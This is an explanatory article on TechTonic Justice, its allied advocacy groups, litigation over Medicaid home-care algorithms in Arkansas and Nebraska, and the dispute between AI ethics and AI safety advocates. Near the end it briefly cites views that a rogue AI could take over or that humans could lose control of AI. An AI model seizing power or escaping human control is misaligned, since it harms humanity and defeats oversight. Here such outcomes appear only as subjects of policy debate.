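# TechTonic Justice, its allied organizations, and the debate over present AI harms and AI safety

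## TechTonic Justice and the organizations around it

TechTonic Justice is a US nonprofit that opposes the use of artificial intelligence to make decisions about low-income people. Kevin De Liban, its founder and president, launched it in November 2024 after more than 12 years as a legal aid attorney in Arkansas. Legal aid is free civil legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer, often with evictions, debts or public benefits. In Arkansas, De Liban defeated the state's use of an algorithm that had cut home care for thousands of disabled people. He says the organization grew out of that fight and others like it.

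The benefit in that case was Medicaid home care. Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, which states run under federal rules. Its home care programs pay for help with things like eating, washing and getting out of the house, so that disabled or elderly people can avoid moving to an institution. Many states leave much of the decision about how much help each person gets to an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person. Some systems apply a fixed scoring formula that a clerk could work through by hand, while others use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data. TechTonic Justice campaigns against both. The organization describes its target as "AI, algorithms, and related technologies" in *TechTonic Justice*, its profile on the nonprofit job board Idealist.

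Researchers and campaigners who worry about AI fall roughly into two communities. The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability and power in systems that are already in use. The AI safety community works mainly on keeping increasingly capable AI under human control and on preventing catastrophes, including human extinction. TechTonic Justice belongs with the first by subject matter, but its vocabulary, with phrases like "local justice movements" and "frontline advocates," comes from poverty law and community organizing.

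De Liban explained the founding of TechTonic Justice to the broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar in August 2026. He had encountered these technologies first in Medicaid, then in other benefits, and later in housing, employment and schooling, and had decided that "we're all woefully underprepared" for the suffering to come. He thought the groups already working on AI could not both fight the immediate harm and build the long-term power to change the systems behind it. He also said that society was devoting no resources to fighting the technology from the ground up. That claim is too strong if taken literally, because De Liban had helped two national organizations build a resource for such fights while he was still in Arkansas. His complaint about long-term power is easier to defend, because research and litigation do not by themselves organize people.

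TechTonic Justice trains legal aid programs to identify harmful systems and litigate against them. It runs community education for service providers and organizers, who often see the effects of an algorithm without knowing that one is involved. It also gives direct technical and legal support, such as help with a lawsuit, with teaching materials or with mobilizing people against a particular system, and tries to get affected people a larger say in AI policy proposals. The organization works from Los Angeles and offers its services nationwide, with an emphasis on the South and the West Coast. Its openings on Idealist include a civil rights attorney and organizing directors for Arkansas and California. Hiring organizers as well as lawyers fits De Liban's account of what was missing.

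### The neighboring groups

Upturn, a research and advocacy group in Washington, is the closest to TechTonic Justice in subject. Its staff, who include technologists, aim to help legal aid organizations and nonprofit attorneys "interrogate, litigate against, and improve" benefits technology, according to Upturn's *Public Benefits* page. They also study hiring software and eviction records. "Calculated Need," an October 2025 Upturn report by Miriam Osman, Emily Paul and Emma Weil, examines the algorithms that decide eligibility for Medicaid home care. It concludes that states do not design these systems to meet people's needs, and that the systems are "political and budgetary tools" for controlling access to care.

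That claim is about purpose, which is harder to prove than error. It also changes what would count as a remedy, because if a formula exists to ration a fixed budget, correcting its mistakes for one person may only move the shortfall to another.

The National Health Law Program, founded in 1969, litigates and advocates on health care for people with low incomes. Its lawyers work on many topics besides AI, and their 2026 publications also cover immigration checks and the burden of Medicaid paperwork in rural areas. On November 13, 2026, it published a brief on the use of AI in prior authorization, where an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient can have it. The brief covers the equity and due process problems this raises and recent state attempts to regulate it, and finds that existing safeguards fall well short.

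The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC, uses privacy and consumer protection law to challenge similar systems. It sues government agencies, files complaints with regulators and comments on proposed rules, usually on behalf of the public at large. In January 2024 it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Thomson Reuters over software that flags suspected fraud in public benefits. In February 2025 it sued the Office of Personnel Management and the Treasury over access to federal personnel and payment records by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

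The AI Now Institute studies the companies that build AI. Its June 2025 report, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. TechTonic Justice starts instead with one person's benefits notice. The two approaches have been converging, though. Amba Kak, a co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, has said that it concentrated on government policy and came to see that policy levers will fail unless people build power from below. De Liban describes the gap he set out to fill in similar terms.

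| Organization | Main tools | Whom it works for or with | Connection to TechTonic Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upturn | Technical and policy research | Legal aid and nonprofit lawyers | Partner in a joint project |
| National Health Law Program | Health litigation and policy | Low-income patients and their advocates | Partner in a joint project and a lawsuit |
| EPIC | Privacy law, complaints to regulators, policy | The general public | Similar subject matter |
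| AI Now Institute | Research on corporate power, policy | Policymakers and social movements | De Liban contributed to its 2025 report |

The connection to AI Now is limited. Brennan and colleagues list De Liban among some fifty people who gave "contributions and feedback" on their report. The list also includes Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Contributors with such different jobs may not all share the report's conclusions, so AI Now's positions are not necessarily De Liban's.

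### The Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub

The joint project is the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a website and collaboration that helps advocates fight harmful technology in public benefits. Upturn's *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub* announcement lists the founders as Upturn, the National Health Law Program and Legal Aid of Arkansas, De Liban's employer at the time. They had noticed that people usually learn about a state's benefits software only after it has started cutting people off, and they wanted advocates to step in while a state is still planning or buying a system. They also offered case studies of different kinds of intervention. Advocates stopped a bad algorithm before it took effect in Missouri, ended the use of one already running in Arkansas, and got errors fixed faster at the Social Security Administration.

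The founders were also wary of overemphasizing the technology. Upturn wrote that software "cannot fix underfunded benefit programs," and that one aim of the Hub was to help advocates recognize when a technical fix is only a distraction from the underlying policy.

By October 2026, the National Health Law Program was describing the Hub as a joint effort with Upturn and TechTonic Justice, and no longer listed Legal Aid of Arkansas. The most likely explanation is that De Liban took the role with him when he changed jobs, though that is an inference from the names. The alliance among these organizations is partly a working relationship among a few lawyers and technologists who recur across the field. Elizabeth Edwards, who helped develop the Hub for the National Health Law Program, speaks for the organization in the Nebraska lawsuit described below. Paul and Weil, who worked on the Hub for Upturn,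 later co-wrote "Calculated Need."

### Bessey v. Nebraska

Nicholas Bessey, a Nebraskan with developmental disabilities, had received Medicaid services at a high level of care for 14 years. In September 2025 the state's Department of Health and Human Services (DHHS) notified his sister and guardian, Angela Bessey, that his annual budget would be "Intermediate" and that his level "has not changed." The notice gave no dollar amount, but the department was cutting his budget by 35 percent, from $194,279.86 to $126,437.19. According to his lawyers, his condition had not improved.

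The assessment had changed. On July 1, 2025, Nebraska began using interRAI, a set of questionnaires and scoring methods from an international research network, to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. Nebraska DHHS's *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) explains the procedure. An assessor reads the person's records, interviews the person and those around them, and answers standard questions, most of them about the previous three, seven or thirty days. The system uses the answers to sort the person into a group with similar needs. Each group has a case-mix index, a number that determines the person's budget tier, with 1.0 representing average use of resources. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*, a report on other Nebraska families, gives the range for the intermediate tier as 0.76 to 1.23. This is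 a fixed-formula automated decision system, and the state's description of the scoring includes no machine learning.

Because the index belongs to the group, correcting an answer should change a budget only if it moves the person into a different group whose index falls in a different tier. That would explain what has happened to families who appeal. At a hearing in January 2026, the Besseys pointed to wrong answers about Nicholas's medications, health conditions, need for help with meals and race. The department's order listed these answers but upheld the cut because the family had not shown that changing any of them would affect his funding. Curt Safranek, whose son scored 1.23 and missed the next tier by 0.01, told Flatwater Free Press about a list of 49 issues and errors. The department changed several answers, but the score stayed the same.

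A family cannot show which answers matter without knowing the rules that connect answers to tiers, and most of the legal argument grows out of this problem. In Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), which they filed on March 19, the Besseys' lawyers make three main kinds of claim:

- The state denied Nicholas due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, by sending a defective notice and by keeping the criteria for the tiers secret.
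- Nebraska law requires a public hearing before an agency adopts a general standard that affects people's private rights, and the department never held one on these criteria.
- State law requires an "objective assessment process" for disability funding, and nobody can judge whether a process is objective when its criteria are hidden.

The lawyers also dispute the accuracy of Bessey's own assessment, but those three claims could succeed even if interRAI measured need perfectly. The lawyers ask the court to restore his budget and to stop the state from using the system until it adopts lawful rules. They also ask that people whose funding rose under interRAI keep the increase.

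Nebraska DHHS reports that of 4,570 renewal assessments using interRAI through May 2026, 53 percent left the person in the same tier, 24 percent led to a higher one and 17 percent to a lower one. Under the previous tool, from 2018 to 2024, 77 percent of renewals brought no change, about 13 percent an increase and 10 percent a decrease. The department attributes the difference mostly to timing, because it used to reassess people only when their care team asked, and families had no reason to ask when needs had shrunk. That explanation is reasonable, and the fact that increases outnumbered decreases is evidence against the view that interRAI only takes care away. De Liban commented on the case that wherever states use such systems, people end up without medical care, food or money for their bills, but that comment leaves out the increases.

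These totals cannot show whether any particular cut was correct, however, and appeals have provided little check. By the end of January 2026, the department had closed 107 appeals without reversing any decision at a hearing, according to Flatwater Free Press. It upheld 61 decisions, and the other 46 appeals were dismissed or withdrawn, some after staff had adjusted the results. The department says its appeals office operates independently of the disability division. The division's director, Tony Green, signed the final order in Bessey's case.

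Only lawyers from Legal Aid of Nebraska signed the March petition. The group's May 8 press release, *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026), names three partners: the state advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, the National Health Law Program, and TechTonic Justice. The release does not say how they divide the work, but the partners' statements suggest an answer. Edwards spoke about Medicaid procedure, which she said the state must follow whether it uses "sophisticated software or a pen and paper." De Liban presented Nebraska as the latest of several states to cut benefits with "AI-related technologies." So the local office seems to handle the client and the court filings, while the national health lawyers contribute knowledge of Medicaid, and TechTonic Justice brings experience with comparable systems elsewhere and a public argument about AI. Edwards's point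 would apply even if no computer were involved, and it is probably the safer one to put before a judge.

The case is still open. Under the Nebraska statute that the lawyers invoked, filing the petition suspends the department's order, so the cut may never have reached Bessey's care. Legal Aid of Nebraska has since announced a ruling that allows a lawsuit over "opaque, algorithm-driven funding decisions" to go forward, though such a ruling does not decide who is right. The announcement is an undated headline that does not name the case, but the lawsuit is very probably this one.

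Pressure outside the court has moved the state somewhat further. In April 2026 legislators required a supervisor to review every assessment that lowers a person's tier. In August, after complaints from families and advocates, the department announced in *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (Nebraska DHHS, 2026) that it would choose an outside evaluator by competitive tender. In September two parents who work in mental health told a state advisory committee that officials had made typing errors when they copied the case-mix table. In one of their examples, a person in need lost nearly $68,000, almost exactly the size of Bessey's cut (Bamer, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*, 2026). The department promised to look into the claim. Green expects the outside evaluation in the spring of 2027 and refused to suspend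 reductions until then, because continuing the increases without the reductions would create a budget problem. That answer suggests that the cuts help to pay for the increases in Nebraska, though it does not prove the thesis of "Calculated Need."

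## The case that AI's harms are already here

TechTonic Justice opens its homepage by saying that fears about AI "aren't just for a grim, imagined future." The word "just" allows for future dangers, though "imagined" suggests that the organization takes them less seriously. It then lists what officials, landlords and employers already do with AI, such as cutting Medicaid, refusing tenants and labeling schoolchildren as likely criminals. Whether attention to future dangers takes something away from the people affected by these uses is a separate question.

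In *AI Means 'Oh No' for Low-Income Americans*, an essay he wrote for Inequality.org soon after Donald Trump returned to office, De Liban argues that AI now helps decide whether poor people get care, housing, work and credit, and whether they keep their children. He says a landlord or caseworker who makes mistakes or is biased can hurt a few hundred people at most, but the same fault in software can reach thousands or millions. The people affected often do not know that software was involved, because agencies and companies often have no duty to tell them. He also argues that the result looks like an objective finding about need, even when its real purpose is to cut benefits, and that anyone who contests it must disprove a calculation they cannot see.

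De Liban then argues that the usual checks fail. Voters did not punish the governors of Texas and Florida for broken benefits systems. One developer of Medicaid eligibility software won $6 billion in contracts even though its systems had failed in similar ways in several states. Lawsuits usually come after the harm, offer limited relief, and require lawyers poor people cannot afford. His claim that AI has not delivered its promised advances in science is no longer true, but his argument does not depend on it.

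Scale also has an advantage, because an agency can correct a fault in one program for everybody at once, which it could never do with the habits of several hundred caseworkers. But somebody has to find the fault first, so De Liban's argument depends heavily on how hard it is to see how these systems work, which he learned in Arkansas.

### The Arkansas home care case

Until 2016, a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) decided how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person got. The nurse originally asked about 30 questions, according to *ARChoices*, a guide Legal Aid of Arkansas wrote for recipients in about 2017. In 2013 the state introduced a questionnaire with more than 280, but the nurse still set the hours. In January 2016 the state merged two home care programs into one, called ARChoices. Nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm called Resource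 Utilization Groups (RUGs) now set the hours based on the answers.

The algorithm came from interRAI, the same research network whose questionnaires Nebraska now uses. The journalist Colin Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reported that only about 60 of the items affected the result. The algorithm scored these and followed a kind of flowchart to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. The items included diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis, treatments such as dialysis, symptoms such as fever, and equipment such as ventilators. They also covered how much help the person needed to move in bed, use the toilet and eat. "Eating" meant getting food into the mouth, so needing help with cooking did not count. Needing help with bathing did not count either, De Liban said in the 2025 CXOTalk interview *AI FAILURE*.

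These omissions look absurd in a program that pays for help with baths and meals. The formula could still have been accurate on average, since most people who cannot bathe alone may also need help getting out of bed, which it did count. But it would misjudge people who need one kind of help without the other. It was also very sensitive to small differences in scores. Lecher found that for some people, scoring three instead of four on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours of help a month.

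Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. It is unclear how typical her cut was. A state review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of recipients, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The state said that many others had gained hours, but it released no data on the size of the gains or losses. The available figures come from people who fought the cuts. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit alleged an average loss of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Most of the roughly 100 people who went to Legal Aid of Arkansas had lost between 20 and 60 percent, but people with large losses are the most likely to call a lawyer. De Liban later told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the formula cut most recipients from about eight hours a day to five, which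 is hard to reconcile with the state's finding that fewer than half lost any hours.

The evidence of outright error is better. In October 2016, at a federal trial over the cuts, De Liban asked interRAI's president, Brant Fries, to work out by hand which group a plaintiff named Ethel Jacobs belonged in. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state restored her hours. The private company that ran the software had installed a version that ignored diabetes problems. Fries later reported that this had hurt about 19 percent of recipients, though he considered the choice of version a close call and refused to call it an error. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The company's president told Lecher that this was "an error on our part."

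Nobody at the agency had caught these errors. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could explain it. Appeals did not expose the errors either. Of 196 people who had appealed at one point, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. This strongly supports De Liban's claim that people cannot contest what they cannot see.

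State officials defended the system by saying that the nurses' discretion had invited favoritism, though recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of any. Fries said that the formula was based on research and let a state divide limited money rationally. He put much of the blame on Arkansas, which had ignored his advice to phase the changes in and let staff adjust the results. The algorithm set only the proportions between groups, and the state chose the actual hours. DHS later admitted that it had lost the data behind those choices. A more generous state could have run the same algorithm with far fewer cuts, and De Liban himself told Lecher that the larger problem was that people got too little help overall.

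### What the courts decided

Court records describe a narrower victory than De Liban does in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, TechTonic Justice's account of the campaign. De Liban writes that "the algorithm was thrown out by a court," but neither of the two lawsuits ended with a ruling that the algorithm was inaccurate or unfair.

In the federal case, Jacobs argued that the state had to base its decisions on standards that people could find out, and to tell them properly why it was cutting their care. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for the state on the standards and for Jacobs on the notices in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). The state then rewrote its notices and went back to using the algorithm.

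Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017 over how the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) had adopted the new rule. The court temporarily stopped the state from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that DHS had not told the public enough about the nature and significance of the change, according to a DHS summary. He barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Because the ruling rested on inadequate public notice, it would have blocked even an excellent formula. The lawyers in *Bessey v. Nebraska* make a similar claim about a missing public hearing, and if they win on that ground alone, Nebraska could likewise hold the hearing and continue.

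Arkansas's DHS took public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted the ban on the algorithm on October 8, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Political pressure then ended its use. One lawmaker told recipients at a committee meeting that, because of their "intense pressure," it was "not the system we want." In January 2019 the state moved to a different method. Officials had proposed estimating the minutes of help a person needed with tasks such as dressing, eating and bathing, as part of a wider effort to slow the growth of Medicaid spending, the newspaper reported.

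The episode fits De Liban's belief that lawsuits work best alongside organizing and publicity. It also weakens his claim that political accountability fails, though it took three years and a great deal of unpaid effort by very sick people. The ban also delayed applications for care. DHS said it had no lawful way to assess anyone while the ban lasted, and by October almost 2,400 applications were waiting. De Liban argued that nurses could have done the assessments as before. But in June a federal Medicaid official had told the state that they could not, because the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion," the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. De Liban replied that federal regulations did not require an algorithm. Even so, the state may not have been able to simply return to human judgment.

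### Inescapable AI and its figures

In November 2024 the new organization tried to measure how far such systems reach. TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* takes in AI "of any level of technical sophistication," so a scoring formula like the one in Arkansas counts alongside machine learning. Its main finding is that essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States have some basic aspect of their lives decided by AI. Low-income here means an income below twice the federal poverty line. The report breaks the total down by area:

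| Area | Low-income people exposed | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 73 million | Eligibility, home care, treatment approval |
| Food assistance (SNAP) | 42 million | Eligibility, fraud detection |
| Housing | 39.8 million | Tenant screening |
| Employment | 32.4 million low-wage workers | Hiring, monitoring, setting gig workers' pay |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 million | Treatment approval |
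| Medicare Advantage (private plans for older and disabled people) | 16.5 million | Treatment approval |
| Schools | 13.25 million children | Predicting dropout or crime |
| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 million | Eligibility, checks on assets |
| Language services | 5 million | Translation |
| Domestic violence | 2 million | Police risk assessment |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 million | Eligibility, identity checks, fraud detection |
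| Child welfare | 72,000 children | Predicting neglect |

These rows add up to about 266 million exposures, or 2.9 for each of the 92 million people, so the categories overlap heavily. The three kinds of health coverage alone total 120 million. The average is rough because the employment row counts low-wage workers, some of whom live in households with higher incomes.

A more serious difficulty is that the figures measure exposure to AI rather than harm. A person counts as exposed when AI plays some part in a process that applies to them, whatever the outcome. The Medicaid figure is larger than the program's 2026 enrollment of roughly 67 million, so it must include nearly everyone who was enrolled when the organization did its count. Many of them will have applied, qualified and received coverage without trouble. The figure for disability benefits also includes planned uses of AI. TechTonic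 Justice concedes in its executive summary that the decisions "may not be universally negative," but the summary has no estimate of how many are wrong.

The report gives three examples of scale: 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas who lost home care hours, 40,000 people in Michigan whom the state falsely accused of unemployment fraud, and 4 million in Texas who faced the "potential loss" of health insurance. The Michigan figure counts people who were wronged. The Arkansas figure counts people whose hours were cut, some of which cuts may have been justified, and the Texas figure again counts people exposed to a possible harm. Such distinctions tend to be lost when others repeat the figures. The Nation's *We All Hate AI, but if You're Poor, It Can Really Ruin Your Life* quotes the main finding without the word "essentially," and the introduction to the CXOTalk interview describes AI as making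 "life-altering decisions for 92 million Americans."

The broad definition of AI is also open to question. If it covers any software that applies rules, the finding means little more than that government agencies and large companies use computers, which they did long before the recent advances in AI. TechTonic Justice answers that the new systems descend from the old ones, and that it is better to object before either becomes an accepted way to make such decisions. A simpler reply is that a person left in bed all day is no better off if the cause was a flowchart rather than a neural network.

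Arkansas's experience supports that reply. On a second page also titled *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban describes the system that replaced RUGs as less technically complex. Yet it classified 30 percent of the people on the program as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal. Legal Aid sued again. The state settled in 2023, agreeing to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000* (2023).

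But this reply makes AI less central to the argument. If a simple system can do as much damage as a complicated one, the causes are strict rules, careless implementation and weak rights of appeal, and a law aimed at advanced AI would not address most of them.

### Wrongful denials in Medicaid eligibility

KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, published in July 2026 and also in a version for the public broadcaster NPR, investigates the software that decides who qualifies for Medicaid. It comes closer to showing actual injuries than any count of how many people are exposed. At least 25 states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run such systems for Medicaid and other benefits.

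Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare inflammatory disease, takes eight medications a day. In August 2025 she applied for a Medicaid program for disabled people who work, which counts only half of some applicants' earnings. The state rejected her application in September, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. The state already had information about her disability, but her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, believes the software failed to register it and therefore applied the wrong income formula. Noon paid for her medicines herself until the state reversed its decision in January.

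Texas enrolled Lilly Livingston, who has Down syndrome and was recovering from jaw surgery, in a limited program for cancer screening and family planning. The state admits the mistake but denies that her coverage lapsed, while her lawyer says it did. Advocates in Michigan had complained of a similar fault in 2024. Michigan has since changed its software to check every other kind of coverage before approving the limited one, though a spokesperson said the change was "not to correct system errors." In Tennessee, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state had broken federal law and the Constitution. The ruling came in a class action by Medicaid recipients who said that the state's Deloitte-built system did not reliably test whether disabled people qualified.

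Deloitte says it found no anomalies that routinely deny Medicaid to disabled people, and Michigan says it knows of no systemic problem. KFF Health News could not say how many people had wrongly lost coverage. Kolosova's office hears of perhaps two or three refusals a month from the program Noon applied to. That small number leaves out everyone who gave up or never found a lawyer. Michigan's enrollment in the category that includes disabled people fell by 10 percent over about four years. The drop may be a sign of wider errors, but the state attributes it to several things, including post-pandemic renewals and moves to other kinds of coverage.

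Wrongful denials happen in more than one state and have grave consequences, but nobody knows how common they are. The reporting does not describe the software as AI, and the faults look like ordinary mistakes in the order and content of its rules. These cases fit TechTonic Justice's broad definition, but they would be poor evidence about the dangers of machine learning.

### Automation, AI or denial

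In *Austerity Intelligence*, a June 2025 essay for the website Tech Policy Press, De Liban urged advocates to treat AI as "an illegitimate way to make key life decisions." He wrote that there were no examples of AI improving access to jobs, housing, health care, education or public benefits on a scale that matched its harms. From this he inferred that AI's underlying purpose is to entrench inequality.

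The claim about benefits concerns only access to five things, not the value of AI in general. It is nearly impossible to check, because nobody has counted the harms and correct approvals attract neither lawsuits nor reporters. Some people in Arkansas and Nebraska received more care after their states switched to an algorithm, and De Liban does not weigh their gains against the losses. The inference about purpose is even weaker. In the CXOTalk interview he was more careful, saying that some systems are meant to do harm but others merely make life easier for an official or a boss at the expense of the person affected.

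De Liban's strongest argument for calling AI illegitimate is that human decision-makers are "generally easier to challenge and hold accountable." Arkansas nurses told people "it's not me; it's the computer," which they could not have said if they had set the hours themselves. But De Liban does not compare appeals against the algorithm with appeals against nurses before 2016, which would be a fair test of his claim. He also pointed out in the same interview that having a person involved is not enough. He said a doctor at one health insurer was signing off about 60 requests a minute.

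Taken literally, the essay would rule out letting software decide a Medicaid application, even to approve it. De Liban and his allies have been less absolute in practice. When he helped launch the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, he and the other founders wrote that technology can make it easier and faster to apply for benefits, according to Upturn. TechTonic Justice's *Resources* page warns nonprofits and government agencies that AI "often isn't the right fit," which implies that it sometimes is. The organization's *Decision Guide for Considering AI Use* also suggests that some uses are acceptable, since it asks these groups whether they have full access to a system's criteria, whether anyone has meaningfully tested those criteria, and how they will monitor for harm.

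De Liban's position seems best described as an objection to automated denial, meaning software that takes away or refuses something a person needs without a reason they can understand and contest, though he has not put it that way himself. Most of his complaints hardly apply when a program correctly approves someone, since that person has nothing to appeal. But approval and denial can be hard to tell apart. In Lilly Livingston's case, the error was an approval for a program that covered almost nothing she needed.

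## How the AI ethics and AI safety communities argue over priorities

De Liban's complaints about benefits software do not depend on whether advanced AI could kill everyone. The two concerns conflict only when people have to decide which deserves more attention, money and legislation. Much of the AI safety community would give priority to catastrophic risk, which many writers call existential risk. This is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Critics in the AI ethics community reply that talking about this risk mainly helps the companies that build AI.

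### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

In a chapter of *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute asks who benefits when companies announce that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI is a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. The institute argues that promising AGI helps companies raise money and makes AI look inevitable, which gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. It adds that the promise lets technologists pose as experts on hospitals and schools, at the expense of the nurses and parents who know those places.

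AI Now extends the criticism to people who warn about AGI. It argues that their descriptions of AI as immensely powerful make it more attractive to buyers and encourage the US government to race China for it. AI Now calls this a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. It also says the warnings have reduced the policy debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower.

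This argument is about the effects of extinction warnings, so it could be right even if everyone who gives them is sincere. But AI Now does not measure how much investment or adoption the warnings have caused, and companies have other ways to attract both. The chapter also emphasizes the "shallowness" of current models, a judgment that has become harder to defend since 2025.

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, has published a more accusing version of this argument. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, it argues, answer such evidence by pointing to a larger harm in the future. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for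 a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, with problems like discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's extinction warning and praised its "voluntary rules." A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act. This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it does not show that the extinction warnings caused that push, because industries lobby against regulation with or without such warnings.

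AlgorithmWatch's official position is milder. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says that the organization takes long-term risks seriously and objects to AGI as the "sole focus." The paper mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. If someone multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present injury. Loi and colleagues object that the 1 percent is a guess and that this kind of calculation does not account for rights. They add that such calculations tend to miss another route to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats.

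They add that companies lose nothing by worrying about superintelligence, because if AI stays under control their profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. The argument may hold for funding safety research, but it does not hold for a ban on building superintelligence, which many safety campaigners now want.

AI Now does not appear to have softened its view in 2026. According to summaries on AI Now Institute's *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in November, and in October Kate Brennan tried to move a New York Times discussion away from "abstract risk." When AI Now comments on AI systems that misbehave, it treats the problem as corporate negligence. Its researcher Boyan Milanov, for example, blamed companies for neglecting standard cybersecurity. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru was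 blunter that month, telling Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that the companies' warnings were "a ploy for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to control their own regulation.

One objection to the claim that fear of extinction is good for business is that many executives have dismissed that fear. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has profited enormously from AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. The objection is weaker now because, according to Samrat X and Sharma (2026) in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk were all backing calls to slow AI down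 by September 2026. Samrat X and Sharma suspect self-interest too, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

The history of AI safety counts against the idea that companies made the danger up. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the AI safety community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked outside the companies. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI began. Some recent warnings also criticize the companies. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." This evidence does not refute AI Now's argument, since a company can profit from a warning it did not invent.

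### The case for putting catastrophe first

One of the plainest statements of the opposite view is *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a January 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University. Its author thinks extinction could be more likely than not, through either a sudden takeover by a rogue AI or a gradual loss of human power. The essay concludes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct," and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

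The possible loss is large even if only people alive today are counted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Franzen. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 10 percent chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the figure would still be eight million. AlgorithmWatch's objection to counting endless future generations does not apply to this version of the argument, but its complaint about guesswork does, because Hubinger's number is a personal judgment about something that has never happened.

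Extinction or a permanent loss of control also could never be corrected. Arkansas, by contrast, gave up its home care algorithm after three years of lawsuits and protest, which was a cruel way to correct a mistake but did correct it.

The speed of AI progress is also part of the debate. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term," according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Because laws and treaties usually take years, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, whom Loi and colleagues quote and criticize, argue that some solutions "need to be started well in advance."

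The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risk, applied this reasoning in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The requirement for public buy-in would apply even if engineers had solved every technical problem, which brings the statement closer to the AI ethics community's interest in who gets to decide.

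Like AI safety researchers, the founders of the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, who are on TechTonic Justice's side of the debate, wanted to act before harm occurred. But the founders can point to earlier failures of the same kind, while safety researchers have to argue from smaller incidents and from theory.

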